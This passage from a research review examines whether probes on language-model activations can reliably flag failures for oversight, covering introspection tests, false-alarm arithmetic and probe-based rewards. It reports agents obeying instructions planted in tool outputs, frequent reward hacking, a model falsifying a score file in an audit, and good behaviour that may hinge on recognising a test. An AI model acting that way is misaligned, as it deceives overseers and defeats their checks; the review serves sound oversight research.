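The replication suggests that Anthropic's post-training does something that Meta's doesn't. Another possibility is that Llama detects the injection but doesn't report it. *Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) found this pattern in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model denied the injection in its answers, but the logit lens showed clear signs of detection that weakened in the last layers. As with stated confidence, the model's usual answers left out information it held internally. When the prompt included accurate information about how a model might introspect, sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

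Others doubt that the models detect anything. *Introspection or entropy* tested 14 open models and checked whether injecting a concept also made them more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated factual questions. It traced the changes to how confident the model was in "yes" or "no" before the injection. For example, if a model is almost certain of "no", a disturbance may make "yes" more likely whatever the question. This wouldn't explain how a model names the right concept, and the experiment included no Claude models.

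In *LLM Introspection*, Derek Shiller (2026), an outside expert who commented on the J-lens research, reviews a year of such experiments and repeats several on many models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection in open models. One complication is that some models have learned to deny having mental states, which affects their answers whether or not they detect an injection. Shiller adds that outsiders can't directly examine the models most likely to be able to introspect, so the developers would have to show that those models differ from open ones.

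As with OLMo, detecting an injected vector doesn't show that a model can report its own successes and failures. Reporting them may not require the ability to detect injections, since Xi and colleagues trained a model to state fairly accurate confidence without training it to detect injections.

When the detection rate is low, the absence of a reported failure is only weak evidence that the model succeeded. Suppose a model fails on half of its tasks, reports 20% of those failures, and never raises a false alarm. Its reports of failure are always correct, but it has also failed on about 44% of the tasks where it reports nothing.

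### Reading a signal or guessing from the text

A model may report accurately on itself using only the visible text. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues propose that a report should count as introspection only if it is more reliable than any inference an outsider could make with the same amount of computation or less. They had models reason about their own temperature setting and found that models could seem to introspect without meeting this standard.

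The experiments on stated confidence don't settle whether models can report what these signals contain. Xi and colleagues fitted a predictor to the response's length, hesitations, token probabilities and stated confidence. On the three question sets not used in training, this predictor had an AUROC of 0.697, compared with 0.783 for the model they had trained on the probe's scores. The trained model must therefore use other information, but that could be the question's topic, which an outside observer can also see.

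Researchers could test whether a model's stated confidence comes from the internal signal or only from the text by changing the activations and keeping the text fixed. Suppose a model has answered York with a stated confidence of 66, and a probe on its activations also gives 0.66. A researcher could rerun the model on the same text, move the activation before the answer along the probe's direction until the probe gives 0.2, and ask for the confidence again. The stated confidence should fall if it comes from the signal and stay near 66 if it comes only from the text.

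The researcher would also make the opposite change, replacing "I'm not 100% sure" with "I'm certain" and restoring the original activations at the tokens where the probe reads the signal. The number the model reports should stay the same if it relies on the signal and rise if it relies on the wording.

Because steering can also disturb a model in other ways, several controls would help:

- Random directions of the same size should have little effect on the number.
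- When the question is how likely the answer is to be *wrong*, the same steering should raise the number. This would rule out a general push towards low numbers.
- Confidence in an unrelated answer elsewhere in the same conversation should stay the same. If it falls too, the steering has probably made the model's tone more cautious.

Kumaran's steering experiment is a step towards this test, but it steered Gemma 4 along a direction for stated confidence and measured whether the model withheld its answers. The proposed test would steer the model along a direction for correctness and measure the confidence it states. Running it on the base model, the original reasoning model and the model trained on the probe's scores would show whether post-training had taught the model to read the signal or only to make better guesses. The base model would need a few worked examples in its prompt to get it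 to respond with a number.

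## Are the signals reliable enough for oversight?

An overseer who can read a model's activations doesn't have to rely on what the model reports. A probe could check every attempt as the model makes it and flag doubtful ones for a person or a test suite to check. To be useful, the probe has to raise few false alarms when failures are rare, work on tasks it wasn't fitted to, provide information that the output doesn't, and keep working after further training. Most of the evidence comes from post-trained models, so it concerns how useful the signals are after training, not where they came from.

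### Rare failures and false alarms

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of successes, and that 1% of attempts fail. Out of 10,000 attempts, the monitor flags 90 of the 100 failures but also 495 of the 9,900 successes. Only 90 of its 585 alerts, about 15%, are right. The same monitor looks much better where failures are common:

| Share of attempts that fail | Share of alerts that are right |
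|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 50% | 95% |

If 1% of attempts fail, the false alarm rate would have to drop from 5% to about 0.9% for half of the alerts to be right.

AUROC can hide this problem because it averages over every possible threshold, including ones that no overseer could use in practice. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes a probe that predicted whether an agent built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model would carry out an instruction planted in a tool output the agent had read. (This is not the Gao who led the study of hallucination neurons.) Over individual attempts, the probe's AUROC was 0.922. Gao then used separate data to set a threshold meant to allow false alarms in at most 5% of cases. At that threshold, the probe flagged none of the 38 cases in which the agent had carried out the instruction at least once. A few harmless cases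 with very high scores can cause this, because the threshold has to be above most of them.

Thresholds also shifted between datasets. Two related monitors, with thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms, produced 19% and 20% on the test cases.

Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* checks is

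*1 − 0.95ⁿ*

This probability is 40% for ten checks and 64% for twenty. Checks within one task are probably correlated, which would lower these figures, but an agent can take hundreds of steps, and more checks would raise them.

Setting a threshold also takes more data than one might expect. To be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is at most *α*, an overseer needs at least

*m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)*

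independent examples without a failure. That means 59 examples for a rate of 5% and 299 for a rate of 1%. In the test closest to a performance signal, Gao tried to predict whether a web-browsing agent would fail its task. The probe's AUROC was 0.874, but there were only 23 independent examples for setting the threshold, too few for even a 10% limit. Gao's procedure therefore raised no alarms at all.

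### Goodfire's monitors for reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by copying an answer key. A checker may count such an attempt as a success, so a probe fitted to the checker's results could miss it. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) describes probes for the hacking itself. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

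The researchers tested three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three agent benchmarks. They found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and benchmark. Their examples include recognising an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests, and copying a remembered solution despite instructions to solve the problem independently. This definition is broad, and some of these behaviours are much less worrying than tampering with a grader.

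To find a signal of hacking, researchers took the difference between average activations on simple synthetic examples of code. They then searched internet text for passages that strongly activated this direction. The direction isn't limited to code, since one passage was about manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests and another was about a machine learning system that cheated at converting aerial images into maps. But neither passage shows the model itself cheating, so an agent that merely read about cheating might also trigger the monitor.

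Goodfire reports that the probes detect reward hacking "quite effectively", catch cases missed by language models that read the agents' written reasoning, and generalise well beyond their training data. If these claims hold, the probes would be valuable because agents produce far more text than people can review. As an example, the company cites an Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million transcripts.

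Alerts are more likely to be right on these benchmarks, however, because hacking is so common in them. Where half of the attempts involve hacking, 95% of the alerts from the monitor in the example above would be right, and where 96% do, almost all of them would be. In a deployment where one attempt in a hundred was a hack, only 15% of its alerts would be right. The false alarm rate on honest attempts matters most when hacks are rare, but a benchmark on which models nearly always cheat provides few honest attempts for measuring it.

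### Do activations add anything to the text?

As Gao points out, anyone with a model's weights and all the text it has processed could recompute its activations, so the activations contain no information that is unavailable in principle from the text. Their advantage is practical, since a probe reuses numbers that the model has already computed. In Gao's measurements, recording them added no detectable delay to a single request. Activations can also help if the overseer can't see some of the text, such as hidden reasoning.

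Whether this practical advantage is large enough depends on the task and on how good the text monitor is. Gao compared monitors that read only text with monitors that also used activations. The table shows the share of target cases each monitor detected at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| What the monitor predicts | Text only | Text and activations |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 38% | 64% |
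| Whether a model will refuse a request | 61% | 72% |
| Whether an agent will carry out a planted instruction | 5% | 3% |

Activations helped most with high-stakes requests. The text monitor for these requests used only simple features of the wording, while the other two also used predictions from a 14-billion-parameter language model.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports a clearer advantage for activations. Its probes for sabotage beat every monitor that read only an agent's actions, at a fraction of the cost, and didn't need the agent's written reasoning. The researchers warn that false alarms may still be a problem in realistic use. In contrast, *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) cites experiments in which text-only methods predicted or explained models' behaviour as well as methods with access to activations did.

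For ordinary knowledge questions, the model's own output may be the best guide to the right answer. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) took the difference between average activations on right and wrong answers to 50 questions, and used this direction to pick answers. They tested 12 models on three multiple-choice knowledge benchmarks. In all 36 combinations, the direction was less accurate than the model's own choice among lettered options, by 3.4 to 26.0 percentage points.

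The result reversed on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where the direction beat the output in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. So activations may be most useful when a model tends to repeat a popular falsehood. But a direction built from the answers without the questions kept 96% of the accuracy. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from recognising true statements, as in the experiments on truth vectors, rather than from the model assessing its own attempt.

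In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) tested whether an overseer needs the activations of the model under review. They trained probes on instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of similar size to predict whether one model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model that had read the same question.

On the full sets of mathematical questions, the other models' activations worked about as well as a model's own. This was also true of factual questions for two of the three models. But two models both succeeded or both failed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe could do well by predicting what both would do. The researchers therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for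 factual questions and none for mathematical ones.

Most of a forecast's accuracy therefore seems to come from information about the question that any capable model represents. So outsiders with records of a closed model's right and wrong answers could probably use an open model's activations to train a useful predictor of the closed model's mistakes.

### Transfer to new tasks

A probe can be accurate on questions like those used to fit it but fail on other kinds. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, found that error-detecting probes transferred only between tasks that needed similar skills. Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, found a similar pattern for probes that predict whether the model will answer correctly, before it answers.

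Cencerrado and colleagues studied six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, most of them instruction-tuned. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of trivia questions and used the difference between the average for questions it got right and the average for those it got wrong as a probe. They applied this probe, without refitting it, to questions about people's birth years, which countries cities are in, simple sums, Olympic medals, and school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

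For comparison, they trained another predictor on a separate OpenAI model's embeddings of the question text and asked each model to state its confidence. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the six models.

| Questions | Probe | Text embeddings | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
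| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| School mathematics | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The text-based predictor did slightly better than the probe on trivia but lost most of its accuracy on other questions. The probe kept more of its accuracy, which suggests that activations contain information about a model's knowledge that transfers between subjects. But the probe was close to chance on school mathematics.

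Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models represent factual and arithmetical correctness differently. But the probe transferred well to simple sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", so the failure to transfer seems limited to problems that take several steps. That failure doesn't show that the activations lack the information. For Qwen2.5 7B, the probe that Lugoloobi and colleagues fitted to such problems did much better on GSM8K.

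The probe also gave high scores to some questions that the model got wrong. Mistral 7B gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892, ten years too late, and that question had one of the highest scores among those it got wrong. Questions it answered with "I don't know" were at the low extreme, so the direction may track the model's confidence more than whether it is right.

Transfer also varies between model families. Kazei fitted probes to one set of questions and tested them on others. In the Llama model, the probes kept 81% of their lead over always guessing the more common outcome. In the Qwen model, they did slightly worse on average than that guess, and in the Gemma model they did much worse. An overseer therefore can't assume a method that works on one developer's model will work on another's.

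How reliable a probe seems also depends on how researchers label the answers. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes for uncertainty did well on familiar data but largely failed on new data. For long answers, probes trained on an automatic score of factual consistency performed close to chance in every new setting. Probes appeared substantially more robust when a language model judged the answers in both training and testing.

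*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a small neural network that decides when a model should give up on a problem. When trained on GSM8K, the network worked almost as well on the much harder problems of OlympiadBench as one trained on OlympiadBench. Transfer from OlympiadBench to GSM8K was slightly worse but still beat the alternatives tested. Both datasets consist of math problems, so these results fit the view that probes can transfer within a skill.

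When predictors of code correctness transfer to new conditions, much of that transfer comes from recognising hard problems. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had Qwen3-Coder-30B and GPT-OSS 20B write programs and then judge whether each one was correct. They trained some predictors to tell whether the program was correct and others to tell whether the model's verdict was right. They also tested the predictors under conditions that differed from training, moving from algorithmic puzzles to practical tasks or between Python, C++ and Java.

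No predictor of the verdict's accuracy transferred reliably between the two kinds of task. Predictors of the program's correctness transferred better, but largely because they detected problems the model tends to fail. They were much worse at distinguishing correct from incorrect programs for the same problem.

A forecast can be accurate even when it is made before the model writes any code. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe on the hidden states at the end of the prompt predicted whether a model's first attempt at each of 444 programming tasks would pass, with an AUROC of 0.881. Predicting from the length of the prompt gave 0.657. An overseer could use the probe's forecasts to decide which tasks need testing.

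To improve transfer, Campos and colleagues also searched for a part of the activation that controls the model's verdict. They copied parts of the activation from the run on one program into the run on another and checked whether the second verdict changed to match the first. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe restricted to the part they found transferred better between programming languages than any other predictor, with an AUROC 0.09 above that of the model's own confidence and 0.04 above that of the best method without such interventions. The advantage didn't appear consistently in GPT-OSS or between the two kinds of task, so looking for signals that the model uses may help but doesn't guarantee transfer.

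### A falsified score file

Overseers may not know in advance which failures to look for, and the J-lens needs no labelled examples of them. Anthropic used it in a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one scenario, the model had to improve a system's performance score, but it edited the score file instead of improving the system. The word "realistic" appeared on the J-lens list during the sentence in which the model decided to make the edit. Anthropic interprets this as a likely intention to make the false data look plausible. "Manipulation" appeared on the list as the model typed the false values.

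This case shows that the J-lens can reveal a relevant concept while a model does something dishonest, but not how often that happens. Researchers would need many falsified files to estimate a detection rate, including ones where no such word appeared. They would also need honest edits to similar files to estimate a false alarm rate, since "manipulation" might also appear when a model legitimately manipulates data. They would have to choose the words in advance, as with the failure words in the thought-suppression test.

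The overseers could also have found this edit by reading the model's actions. The J-lens is more useful when the output looks normal. For example, when Claude read code with a bug that nobody had pointed out, "ERROR" appeared on the list.

Another of Anthropic's audits used the staged blackmail scenario, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally never resorts to blackmail. Words such as "fictional" appear on the model's J-lens list during the scenario. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for these words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on recognising the test, although suppressing the patterns could also have disturbed the model in other ways.

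Case studies like these are useful for deciding what to investigate next, as with the suppression experiment. Anthropic itself calls the J-lens "an imperfect tool".

### Using a probe as the reward

If a probe can detect errors with little compute, developers may want to reward a model when the probe detects no error, especially where no program can check the answer and human or AI judges are expensive. But optimising a model against a probe can make the probe unreliable, so that its readings improve while the model's behaviour doesn't.

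Goodfire's sales page *Large Language Models* advertises a 58% reduction in hallucinations from using probes as reward signals. The research behind this claim is *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026). The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 12B wrote long factual answers about subjects such as law, history and biology. Gemini 2.5 Pro used web search to label the claims in these answers as supported or false, and the researchers trained probes to predict the labels from Gemma's activations.

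When a probe flagged a claim as probably false, Gemma either kept, retracted or corrected it. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning rewarded high scores. So this training used neither human ratings nor a program that checked answers.

The 58% describes the whole system, which includes the monitor and picks the best of 32 possible corrections. It breaks down as follows:

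| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
| Corrections placed in the answer make later claims more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections resolve the false claims they address | 13 |

Using the trained model without the monitor would therefore give a reduction of about 10%. The original Gemma achieved roughly 31% with the monitor and with corrections placed in its answers, so much of the benefit didn't require probe-based rewards.

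On new answers, 85% of the claims the monitor flagged were false, and it caught 56% of the false claims. Its AUROC in earlier validation was 0.94, so this is another case where a high AUROC came with many missed errors. Of the false claims the monitor caught, the system corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and handled the remaining 42% badly.

Still, the probes seem to have kept working after this training. They selected corrections about equally well whether they used the original model's activations or the trained model's. During training, the researchers ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model couldn't change the activations that determined its reward. They also rewarded legible text that stayed on topic. The trained model made about as many claims as before, so it hadn't improved just by saying less. Gemini supplied both the probes' labels and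 the final evaluation, so the two could share some errors, but the researchers also checked labels by hand.

A Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), found the opposite result in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5 0.5B. The model worked on arithmetic puzzles in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target. Yeung and Ramaswamy fitted a probe at the end of the model's written reasoning to predict whether its next answer would be right.

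The first experiment used RLVR, with a program checking the answers. After 100 training steps, the probe's AUROC had risen from 0.904 to 0.980, while it stayed at 0.562 at random points in the reasoning. This is fairly direct evidence that reward from a checker can make a performance signal easier to read, because the experiment compared a supervised fine-tuned model with the same model after RLVR.

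Yeung and Ramaswamy then replaced the checker's reward with the probe's score. The model's accuracy fell by 25 percentage points, or by 22 when they started from the fine-tuned model. The probe had predicted correctness almost perfectly, but it was a poor reward for training. When they multiplied the checker's reward by the probe's score, so that wrong answers still earned little, accuracy didn't collapse. They tested the probe as a reward only on this small model and one kind of puzzle.

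Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, with ten training runs per setting. They trained Qwen3 4B on tasks whose rewards contained loopholes, and penalised the model when a probe or another language model detected it exploiting one. A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training. Simulated monitors that made only random errors worked as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate before training.

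How developers use the monitor also matters. Discarding the attempts a probe flagged, rather than penalising them, kept the probe's readings stable, but some models still learned to exploit the loophole. No method fully prevented this without reducing performance. These results suggest that developers should keep at least one measure of success out of training and retest a monitor after training before relying on it.

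### Sorting attempts and certifying them

A monitor whose alarms are usually false can still help reviewers choose which attempts to check first. In the example with 10,000 attempts, reviewing the 585 flagged ones would uncover 90 failures, compared with about six in a random sample of the same size. The 495 false alarms may be acceptable if missing a failure is much worse than reviewing an attempt unnecessarily.

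The evidence also supports using probes to allocate computing time. Lugoloobi and colleagues' router sent problems to cheaper models with little loss of accuracy, although a fixed choice of model sometimes did nearly as well. In Yeung and Ramaswamy's puzzles, picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. Stopping at the first answer that scored high enough worked equally well and took about 60% fewer samples. When the model answered only the highest-scoring half of attempts, 98% of its answers were right. Campos and colleagues propose using predictors to decide when to run expensive tests, rather than to replace them.

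In each of these uses, a mistaken reading mainly wastes effort or reduces accuracy, and another check can catch the worst errors. Treating a good reading as proof of success is riskier because nobody looks at the attempt again. In the example, 10 of the 9,415 attempts the monitor doesn't flag are failures, or about 0.1%. That figure depends on the monitor still catching 90% of failures. If a new task or further training reduced its detection rate to zero, as in Gao's test with the planted instructions, about 1% of the unflagged attempts would be failures, and nothing in the monitor's output would reveal the change.

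To notice this, the overseer would have to review a random sample of unflagged attempts, and the sample would have to be large when failures are rare. With a failure rate of 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 would contain one failure on average, too few to distinguish a small change in the monitor from chance.

Honesty has to be assessed separately from correctness, because a model can cheat to get a correct answer or make an honest mistake. A probe learns whatever distinction its labels make, so if the labels had come from the score file that Claude Opus 4.6 falsified, the probe would have learned to count the falsification as a success.
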